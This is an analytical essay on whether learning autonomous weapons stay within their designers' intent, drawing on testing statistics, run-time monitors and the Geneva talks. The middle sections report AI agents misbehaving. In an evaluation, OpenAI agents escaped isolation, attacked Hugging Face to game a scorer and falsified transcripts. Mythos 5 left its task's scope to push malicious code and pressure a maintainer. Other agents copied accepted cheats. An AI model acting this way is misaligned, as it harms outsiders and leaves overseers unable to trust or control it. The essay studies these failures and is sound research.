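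Militaries knowingly accept some such errors. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Accepting an error in advance is different from wanting it, though criminal law sometimes treats foresight of a nearly certain result much like intent.

The forest adds nearly 16 false alarms. If nobody had thought about timber lorries, nobody foresaw this increase. Most people would still call it foreseeable, because a competent designer knows that error rates can rise in untested terrain and should either test there or warn the user. A commander who received that warning and sent the drone anyway should also have expected more errors.

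Suppose instead that the designers had tested the drone in this forest and found a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. On the morning of the attack, a relief convoy arrives with a new kind of lorry that resembles a launcher, and neither the designers nor the commander had any reason to expect it. The resulting strikes are neither intended nor foreseen, and arguably not foreseeable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns of such mistakes when an autonomous weapon relies on target identification that people cannot inspect. If the same software only advised a human, that person might still notice the convoy.

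Critics of this conclusion can rightly say that somebody could have predicted that the drone would eventually mistake an unfamiliar vehicle for a launcher. But that prediction is so general that it fits every learned weapon, and if it were enough, no error would be unforeseeable. Requiring that somebody could have predicted the exact lorry and minute would instead make almost every error unforeseeable, including those on the farmland.

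A more useful test is whether a person had, or should have obtained, information that ought to have changed the decision to launch. The forest error rate is such information, because a commander who knew that about five attacks in six would hit the wrong vehicle would have good reason not to launch the drone. The remark that all models make mistakes would be a reason not to launch only for a commander who was prepared never to use a model.

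### If the drone learned during its hour

In-use learning would change almost everything except the hardware and the hard limits. If the drone added each vehicle it destroyed to its examples of launchers and updated its model with nobody checking, one mistaken attack on a tractor would make further attacks on tractors more likely. The 2 per cent from the tests would then describe an earlier version of the model. Colijn and Podar warn that self-adaptive systems may change in ways operators cannot monitor or control. The Department of Defense directive provides for further testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, but a drone that changes between strikes leaves no time for that.

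The drone's success can also cause problems. Once it has destroyed all the launchers, every further alarm is false, so everything it then learns from its own strikes is wrong. Shah and colleagues observed a related effect in a simulation, where an agent that never stopped learning became so good at felling trees that it usually wiped them out before it learned to spare them.

Learning could also make the drone safer. If its sensors could tell an exploding rocket from a burning timber lorry, it might learn to ignore cranes within a few strikes, and its error rate in forests would fall. But the designers cannot know in advance whether the rate will rise or fall.

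In-use learning therefore makes a particular wrong strike harder to foresee. But a competent designer should see that letting the drone label its own strikes feeds mistakes back into the model. If the designers are at fault for a strike late in the hour, it is mainly because they decided to let the drone do this.

### What is true by construction and what needs evidence

If "within intent" means within the hard limits, the control argument's claim about the weapon is true by construction. The software that enforces the limits is outside the model, so the claim holds whatever parameters the model learns, in training or in use. It depends only on that software working. If a drone loses its satellite signal, for instance, the software might not detect that the drone has drifted out of its area.

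Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noticed that the Pentagon's directive no longer requires developers to "ensure" that weapons perform properly, only to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. This more cautious wording covers the limits on time and area as well as the weapon's general behaviour. It may not last. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the White House had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

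If "within intent" means that a weapon does what its specification rewards, what its designers foresaw or what they wanted, then whether it acts within intent is an empirical question. The answer can differ for the same weapon in different places, as it did when the drone moved from farmland to forest. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) also treats the question as empirical. It defines alignment as the degree to which a military system's behaviour matches what its commanders want, even in novel situations, and proposes it as a criterion for deciding whether the system is ready for use.

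A mathematical proof could not fully replace the evidence. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how machine-learning systems would behave. Better methods of proof would help with some properties, but proving that the drone attacks only launchers would require a definition of "launcher" in terms of the numbers that come from a camera, and engineers turn to learning because they have no such definition.

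Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) argue in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* that designers determine how purposefully an AI system behaves by choosing how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans and which tools it can use. That makes purposeful behaviour controllable in principle. Yet Chiappetta and Mahari accept that a highly purposeful system may cause harm through a chain of actions that no human specified or anticipated. The designers of a weapon can therefore choose its capabilities without choosing or foreseeing what it will do with them.

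The control argument is persuasive partly because it uses both meanings of "within intent" at once. It sounds certain because the limits are hard, and it sounds like a reason for blame because the phrase also suggests that somebody wanted or foresaw the strike. But the drone keeps to its limits equally well on the farmland, where half its attacks hit launchers, and in the forest, where only one in six does.

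## Evidence on whether learned behaviour stays within intent

There is little public evidence on whether learning weapons do what their designers want, because militaries rarely disclose what their autonomous weapons attacked or why. Most of what outsiders know comes from related cases: fighter aircraft flown by machine-learning software, target-recognition software under test, and AI agents on ordinary computers. In 2026, some of these agents attacked people who had nothing to do with the agents' tasks.

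### Learned pilots in real aircraft

The strongest evidence for the control argument comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test whether a model trained by reward could fight another aircraft at close range. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the model learned in "billions" of simulations, where it consistently beat human pilots. But the simulations contained no rule against overloading the airframe, so engineers added one before the model flew a real aircraft.

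Without that rule, a model could have scored well with a turn that would break a real aircraft, so the objective was mis-specified. The engineers corrected it in time, which supports the control argument. They probably caught the problem partly because structural limits are among the first things an aircraft engineer thinks about.

Real flights began in late 2022 with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues on the first flights but some differences from the simulations, which the programme manager had expected. In 2023 the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage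 the AI at any time but did not have to during the dogfights.

According to a Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the team trained and tested the AI agents to comply with requirements including collision avoidance, combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. The aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024). Since nobody used the switch, the learned behaviour itself apparently respected the limits, which supports the control argument better than limits enforced by separate software would.

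Still, 21 flights are few. If every flight had the same independent probability $q$ that a pilot would have to take over, the probability of 21 flights without a takeover would be

$$(1-q)^{21}$$

A system that needed rescuing on about one flight in eight ($q = 0.13$) would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 21 flights without a rescue, so the flights alone cannot rule out a rate that high. The engineers also kept changing the software, so the 21 flights tested a series of different agents.

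A more serious limitation for the debate about weapons is that the agent never had to identify its opponent, which was a known F-16 whose pilot was following safety rules. The X-62A showed that a learned system can steer very well towards a target that people have already identified, much like Devitt's arrow with stabilisers.

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing tested an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. The agent fought beyond visual range, where pilots know their opponents only through sensors. The announcement, *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (Joint Forces News, 2025), describes three flights in which control of the aircraft passed to Centaur, which flew complex manoeuvres and "cued the pilot to fire". On the third flight, on 3 June, it faced a real Gripen D. According to Saab (2025), the testers varied the starting distances and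 speeds and switched off the data from the command system to see how robust the agent was. Switching off the data is the test most relevant to war, because an enemy will try to cut such links.

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) instead says that the first two flights took place in a simulator and that a pilot carried out Centaur's commands on the third. Saab is more likely to be right about its own aircraft, but the discrepancy matters because in Shephard's version Centaur never controlled the aircraft directly. In both versions the pilot decided whether to fire, and Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* adds that the pilot could also take over the flying. The Gripen as tested was therefore not an autonomous weapon in the Geneva sense.

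### Recognising the target

The evidence from target recognition is less reassuring. In 2021 the news site Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force system that had seemed to work well. Its engineers had trained it on images from one sensor, which viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down on several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson said the system was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although it estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

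The false confidence is more dangerous than the errors, because designers often use a model's confidence as a safeguard. The interceptor drone with its penalty of 5 points should attack only if the target is hostile with a probability above 5/6. If its model reports 0.9, the drone expects to gain

$$0.9 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.4 \ \text{points}$$

from an attack. If the true probability is 0.25, the attack will on average lose

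$$5 \times 0.75 - 0.25 = 3.5 \ \text{points}$$

The threshold is correct and the software applies it correctly, but three in four of these attacks hit the wrong aircraft. Raising the threshold helps only if the model's confidence scores are lower when it is wrong.

Later figures are better but show the same weakness. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images, managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Maven's users check what it finds before anyone attacks. A weapon that acted on the same software by itself would have no such check, and its accuracy could fall by half in snow.

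Some test data from Ukraine look much more favourable, but they are evidence about steering, like the X-62A's flights. CSIS reported in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves to a target hit it about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones, which often lose their radio link to jamming. These percentages measure whether a drone reaches the vehicle its operator has chosen, not how often it would choose the wrong vehicle by itself. Public figures on false alarms in combat, which would measure that, are much harder to find.

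### Early demonstrations, and an experiment that never took place

Researchers first demonstrated both ways of departing from intent in computer games. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained a model to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The model found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, without finishing the race. On average, it scored about 20 per cent higher than human players. The designers had rewarded the model for earning points because they assumed that a model that scored well would also win the race.

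*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* showed that the other failure can occur even when the reward is correct. A character in a platform game was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made this much rarer. This result is encouraging for designers who know what to vary, but that is harder to identify on a battlefield than in a game with one coin.

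A much more famous example is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator because the operator kept forbidding strikes. When its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported the story as a real experiment. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

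The story is therefore not evidence of how any weapon behaves. Its reasoning is partly sound, because a scoring rule that counts only destroyed sites does reward silencing whoever forbids the strikes. But the drone would also have to learn that its orders came from a person, where that person was, and that the orders would stop if the person died. A model that only labels images could not learn any of this.

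### Agents that attacked outsiders

By 2026 some systems could do that sort of planning, though they were not weapons. Developers can run a large language model, which is trained on text, as an agent that issues commands to a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. Cybersecurity evaluations test how well such agents can break into practice systems, and two of these evaluations went wrong in July 2026.

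The first was at OpenAI, which had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve. Some took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

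The agents were pursuing a score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure, like the boat in the lagoon. They even anticipated a possible check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built. The incident also bears on hard limits. The isolation was supposed to hold whatever the agents learned, but it failed because the surrounding software did not fully separate them. Restrictions outside a model hold regardless of what it learns only if they have no gaps it can find.

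People could have stopped the agents, but only if they had known what was happening. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI was therefore in the same position as Wiener's operator, who had a working off switch but no information. Activity fell on 12 July when many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

Investigators of a wrongful strike would rely on the weapon's own records, and there is reason to worry about these too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Their own account is also weakened because they had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

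The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 an exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

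Internet access was on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so defenders of the control argument can fairly say that people had removed the limits. But the model still had a task with a described scope, and it left that scope in about a fifth of its runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute's security team noticed the incident from unusual data leaving its systems.

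### Knowing the limit and ignoring it

A possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it misunderstood the situation. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with no connection to the real internet. When a task is too long for a model's working memory, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, then let the model continue.

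After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every observed run, even after sixteen edits. When the researchers added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

That last result supports arguments on both sides. An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, which suggests that people can control such a model by giving it clear orders. But few commanders would accept a weapon that attacked during a ceasefire 12 per cent of the time (3 in 25). The researchers add that such a prohibition would normally be in the model's instructions, and that it may carry less weight in a summary.

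They also built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them to see whether only one model behaved this way. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
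| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

The range from 60 per cent to zero suggests that the behaviour is not an unavoidable result of learning, which is good news for designers. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. However, a zero can be misleading. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, mostly because it ran into practical obstacles, and it might attack if they were smaller. Opus 5.5 and the other recent Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer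 models had better aims or were better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to what they would do. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave plainly invalid arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, and all the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. It matters for human supervision because a person who reads such an explanation will find an innocent reason for a harmful act.

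### Fixed parameters, changing behaviour

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that a model's behaviour can keep changing after its parameters are fixed, contrary to what the distinction between frozen models and in-use learning assumes. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, all using models with fixed parameters. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so an agent could pass all the tests only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

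In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

The parameters $\theta$ were the same in all these cases, but a language model's output also depends on whatever else it has in front of it. If $x$ is the task and $c$ is the rest of the material, such as the team's record, the output is

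$$y = f_\theta(x, c)$$

Freezing the model fixes $\theta$ but leaves $c$ free to change. Engineers who test an agent alone, with an empty record, learn how it behaves for only one value of $c$. This matters for armies that want drones to share information. Suppose a group of drones marks each vehicle that any of them has attacked as a confirmed target, and every drone takes these marks into account. One mistaken strike on a lorry could then make the others more likely to attack similar lorries, although none of them has learned anything in the sense of changing $\theta$. A drone that judges each image separately would not have this problem.

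In Vaid's experiments, catching the first cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and nearly all were labelled "rejected", yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Warnings from honest agents helped a good deal if they came early. Once the check had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat carried no label.

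These findings have limits. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

A defender of the control argument could also point out that people caused much of the trouble. Somebody wrote the faulty test, and a single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised cheating among agents with an empty record from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. This reply is fair, and it gets stronger with time, because although a designer in 2024 might not have thought of testing agents in groups, one who fields cooperating agents after these results appeared would find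 it hard to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable.

### From language agents to munitions

None of these agents was a weapon, and most munitions could not do what the agents did. A language agent can issue any command that its computer accepts, open accounts and write to strangers. The learned part of a guided munition usually produces a label, a position in an image or a steering correction. It cannot coordinate with other munitions unless its designers have given it a radio, and it is not graded in flight. The 60 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5 attempted an attack should therefore not be read as an estimate of how often a drone will hit the wrong target. Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim beyond cybersecurity tasks.

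A narrow set of actions also makes the possible harm easier to predict. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack on another company, but anyone who designs a drone to attack vehicles knows that it may attack the wrong one. Designers of munitions can therefore rarely claim that they didn't expect the kind of harm, though they may still be surprised by how often and where it happens.

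The finding that does carry over is that a limit is weak when it depends on the system it is supposed to restrict. Mythos 5 could describe the scope of its task correctly and still leave it, because only its own behaviour kept it inside. A drone's restriction to one type of target has the same weakness. The result is the same for the people affected, although the causes differ. Mythos 5 seems to have favoured finishing its task over respecting the limit, while a drone breaches its limit by misclassifying a lorry.

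The comparison will become closer if armies use language agents to plan strikes or direct groups of drones. Such an agent could fail in many more ways than a munition can, and its mistakes could kill people.

In other respects, keeping learned behaviour within intent is harder for munitions than for the agents of 2026. An enemy has good reason to deceive a drone, whereas nobody was trying to deceive Mythos 5. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system with a group of US Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, because the system had learned to recognise people walking. These tricks required no technical knowledge, and any competent enemy could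 do something similar. An enemy might also use such tricks to make a drone attack civilians.

Munitions that run the same frozen model also share its errors. Fifty drones may well all mistake the same timber lorry for a rocket launcher, whereas soldiers shown that lorry will not all do so. The earlier calculation for the farmland treated each vehicle as an independent risk. If the model misidentifies one kind of lorry, the mistakes will come in clusters, and an average error rate from testing will not show how many could happen on the worst day.

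Finally, there is much less time to correct a munition than a software agent. The agents at OpenAI were active for several days and damaged computer systems, which people can repair. The drone sent to the forest would make about 23 attacks in its hour, or one every two and a half minutes. Suppose a supervisor can switch it off, but needs ten minutes to find out that the first vehicle it destroyed was a timber lorry. By then the drone will have attacked about four more vehicles, probably at most one of them a launcher.

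## Limits built into a learning weapon, and what states require

If a supervisor needs ten minutes to recognise a mistake, the weapon may make several more before anyone intervenes. Designers therefore try to limit a weapon's behaviour before launch. They freeze the model, limit where, for how long and how many times the weapon can attack, or add a separate monitor that can override the model. Some governments have begun to turn these measures into rules. Each measure makes part of the control argument true, but none can guarantee that the weapon has identified its target correctly.

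### Freezing the model

Freezing a model ensures that the weapon in the field is the one testers approved. After the last test, engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the parameters, and the weapon can be built not to start if the file on board has a different one. Unless the software makes random choices, a frozen model always produces the same output from the same input, so investigators can feed a weapon's recorded images to an identical copy and see how it responds.

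A frozen model still repeats its mistakes, and an enemy can exploit them. Enemy soldiers who capture one drone can try disguises on it until one works, and that disguise will fool every other drone with the same model until the next update. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists vulnerability to deception among the features that distinguish learned models from older, rule-based software. It adds that the performance of learned models declines "unpredictably and without warning" outside the conditions they were trained in.

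Designers can compromise by letting only some parts of a weapon learn. A drone's flight controller might adapt to a damaged propeller while its target recognition stays fixed. The drone still learns in use, but its learning has little effect on what it attacks.

### Area, time and number of attacks

Hard limits on time, area and number of attacks work because software can measure all three. Limiting the number of attacks requires only a counter. A loitering munition that destroys itself on impact does not need even a counter, because it can attack only once, whatever its model has learned.

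These limits also keep the commander's own knowledge from going out of date. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Geneva talks, Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a commander has checked that an area contains no civilian vehicles, and that they then arrive at random, on average one every two hours. The probability that none has arrived after $t$ hours is

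$$e^{-t/2}$$

The probability that the commander's check still holds is 92 per cent after ten minutes, 61 per cent after an hour and 5 per cent after six hours. For the same weapon, the check will probably still hold at the end of a mission with a ten-minute limit, but almost certainly won't with a six-hour limit.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the total harm but does not improve the weapon's aim. If only one attack in six hits a launcher, as in the forest described earlier, then on average more than three out of four attacks allowed by a cap of four will still fail to hit one. A cap on each weapon also does little to limit an operation in which a commander launches fifty weapons.

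A limit on the type of target is much weaker because the weapon has to infer the type with the learned model itself, as with the troop carrier and the bus. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS nevertheless puts types of targets in the same list as duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

Even perfect recognition would sometimes not make an attack lawful. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The attack would be unlawful even if a camera correctly identified the bus as the same one. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The weapon would still have to recognise a tank, but it would not have to determine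 how somebody is using it. The December draft included a restriction of this kind, but it was gone by July 2026.

Bangladesh wanted to go further, telling the Geneva group that humans should control the choice of specific targets as well as the category. The weapon would then have to find the vehicle in the commander's photograph, which is usually easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar vehicle is a launcher. It could still pick the wrong one of two similar lorries, and the commander would have to find every target beforehand, which many autonomous weapons are meant to make unnecessary.

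### A monitor with a simple backup

When engineers use a complicated controller that they cannot fully check, they often pair it with a simple backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this design, called Simplex, which is now a common form of run-time assurance. The learned controller proposes an action, and a monitor short enough for engineers to check thoroughly calculates whether the backup could still keep the system safe after that action. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor hands control to the backup, which can perform only a few safe manoeuvres.

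The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is built on a similar idea. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It does not need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or has misjudged a dive.

A drone can enforce the edge of its permitted area in the same way. If it flies at speed $v$, takes time $\tau$ to react and can brake at a rate $a$, it needs a distance of

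$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 40 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 8 metres per second squared, that is $20 + 100 = 120$ metres. If the navigation system may be wrong by up to 30 metres, the monitor has to take over 150 metres from the boundary. The parameters $\theta$ of the learned model do not appear in the calculation, so the boundary holds however badly the model behaves, and even if it learns in flight. The guarantee depends instead on the brakes, the true navigation error and the absence of any way for the model to bypass the monitor.

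No comparable calculation exists for identifying a target. A monitor that checked whether the drone was about to attack a launcher would need its own definition of a launcher, and engineers do not have one. They can add rough physical rules, such as requiring a launcher to be at least nine metres long, which would exclude cars but not a timber lorry.

Another option is to use a second learned model as the monitor and allow an attack only if both models agree. Suppose each of them wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary vehicles. The probability that both are wrong about the same vehicle is

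$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the errors of the two models. If the errors are independent, this comes to $0.02 \times 0.02$, or 0.04 per cent, which is fifty times better than one model alone. However, two models trained on similar photographs will tend to find the same lorries confusing. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, the joint rate is 1 per cent, so the improvement is only twofold. A second model that uses radar instead of a camera should do better, but designers can find out how much better only by testing both models together.

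Designers can also have the monitor stop an attack when an image differs too much from the training images. This would catch some unexpected cases, but not a lorry that closely resembles a launcher, because its image would not look unusual.

The backup can also cause harm or come too late. Holding fire is the safe choice for a drone hunting launchers, but if a gun defending a ship against missiles holds fire, the crew may die. A munition in its last half-second of flight may have no time to turn away. In its December draft, the GGE on LAWS asks states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A munition that nobody could recall would meet this requirement if it blew itself up at the end of its hour. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that autonomy is in greatest demand where communications fail and no human can step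 in.

### How far testing reaches

Since hard limits cannot guarantee the identity of a target, designers have to rely on tests for it. Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability $p$ of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that $n$ of them pass without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can ask how large $p$ could be before such a clean run became unlikely, say less than 5 per cent:

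$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, the result supports the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails at most 1 per cent of the time. Supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many.

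The bound assumes that none of the 300 trials failed. If one fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, and engineers need roughly 470 trials, with no second failure, to support the original 1 per cent. Correcting the fault changes the weapon's model, so strictly speaking the other 299 results no longer count and the engineers have to start the trials again.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent can lead to many errors in war. If fifty drones examine 200 ordinary vehicles each, they make 10,000 decisions and, at that rate, would mistake ten of the vehicles for targets on average.

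It is also easy to overcount trials. A drone that circles a vehicle may take 100 pictures of it, and if the model gets one wrong it will probably get most of the others wrong too. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of pictures of each vehicle and $\rho$ measures how closely the errors on one vehicle go together (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide). With 3,000 pictures of 30 vehicles and $\rho = 0.9$, the effective number is about 33. The upper bound is then 9 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

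A developer can run millions of simulated trials overnight, but they show only how the weapon performs in the simulator. If the simulated forest has no timber lorries, even a million trials without an error do not show how the weapon would respond to a timber lorry.

### After the model or the battlefield changes

The failure rate is a property of two things together: the model and the situations it meets. If $D$ is the mixture of situations in which the weapon operates,

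$$p = p(\theta, D)$$

The $3/n$ bound applies to the $\theta$ and $D$ used in the tests. Learning during use changes $\theta$, and moving from farmland to forest changes $D$. In either case, the weapon has a new failure rate that nobody has measured.

How wrong the old figure can be depends on how much has changed. Suppose the tests support 0.1 per cent, and the weapon then goes to a place where 98 per cent of situations are like those in the tests and 2 per cent are unlike any of them. In the worst case it fails in all the new situations, and its failure rate is

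$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 per cent. A change in one situation out of fifty can therefore make the weapon about twenty times worse than the tests suggested.

Engineers who retrain a model in a workshop do not always have to repeat every test. They can run the old and new models on the same fresh images and look for disagreements. If the two never disagree in 3,000 independent images, the disagreement rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. The new model's failure rate is then at most the old bound plus 0.1 percentage points, with slightly less confidence than before. The check is quick because nobody has to label the images, but it requires an engineer with time to run it, and neither is available when a drone updates itself between strikes. It also does not show how the model will perform in new surroundings.

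An intelligent enemy makes the statistics even less useful. The bound assumes that situations in war arise at random, in the same proportions as in the tests. But an enemy who finds a disguise that works will use it repeatedly, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common within a day.

Diplomats in Geneva argued about much the same problem. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of the session of 2 September, Mexico said that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. It preferred the term "realistic simulations" but could also accept "representativeness", which the ICRC had raised. Representativeness is the more exact idea. A test is realistic if each trial resembles war, and representative if the trials also occur in the right proportions. An accurate simulation of a forest with one timber lorry would be realistic, but not representative of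 a forest full of them.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine in advance whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The 1977 treaty has more than 170 parties. The United States is not one of them, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers can assess a conventional shell from its design and test results, and their assessment stays valid. They cannot tell from a learned model's parameters what the weapon will attack, so they depend almost wholly on tests, with the limits just described. They also have to decide when an updated weapon counts as a new one. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS recommends a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. A retrained recognition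 model could easily qualify, and an army that retrains every week would then need a review every week.

Nobody can review each new version of a weapon that learns during an attack. Lawyers would have to approve the learning process in advance, which means being satisfied with every model it might plausibly produce. This may sometimes be possible, because the weapon's lawfulness depends less on what it learns when there are fewer protected people inside its hard limits. If those limits confine it to a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships, even a badly degraded model has few civilians to hit. In a town, where the model has to tell protected people apart from soldiers, the weapon's lawfulness depends almost entirely on what it learns.

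The wording on these reviews became stronger during the negotiations. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January consultation objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. By the afternoon of 4 September, the paragraph on legal reviews used the word "must", according to a statement by Türkiye in a United Nations transcript. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that the report should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Outsiders may therefore learn that a review took place without being able to check it.

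### The American directive

The United States has one of the most explicit national rules on learning. Under the Department of Defense directive of January 2023, a system that changes how it operates, for example through machine learning, must be tested again to show that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. Under the directive, a weapon should also complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it should stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

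The retesting rule does not ban in-use learning, but in practice only workshop updates leave time for new tests.

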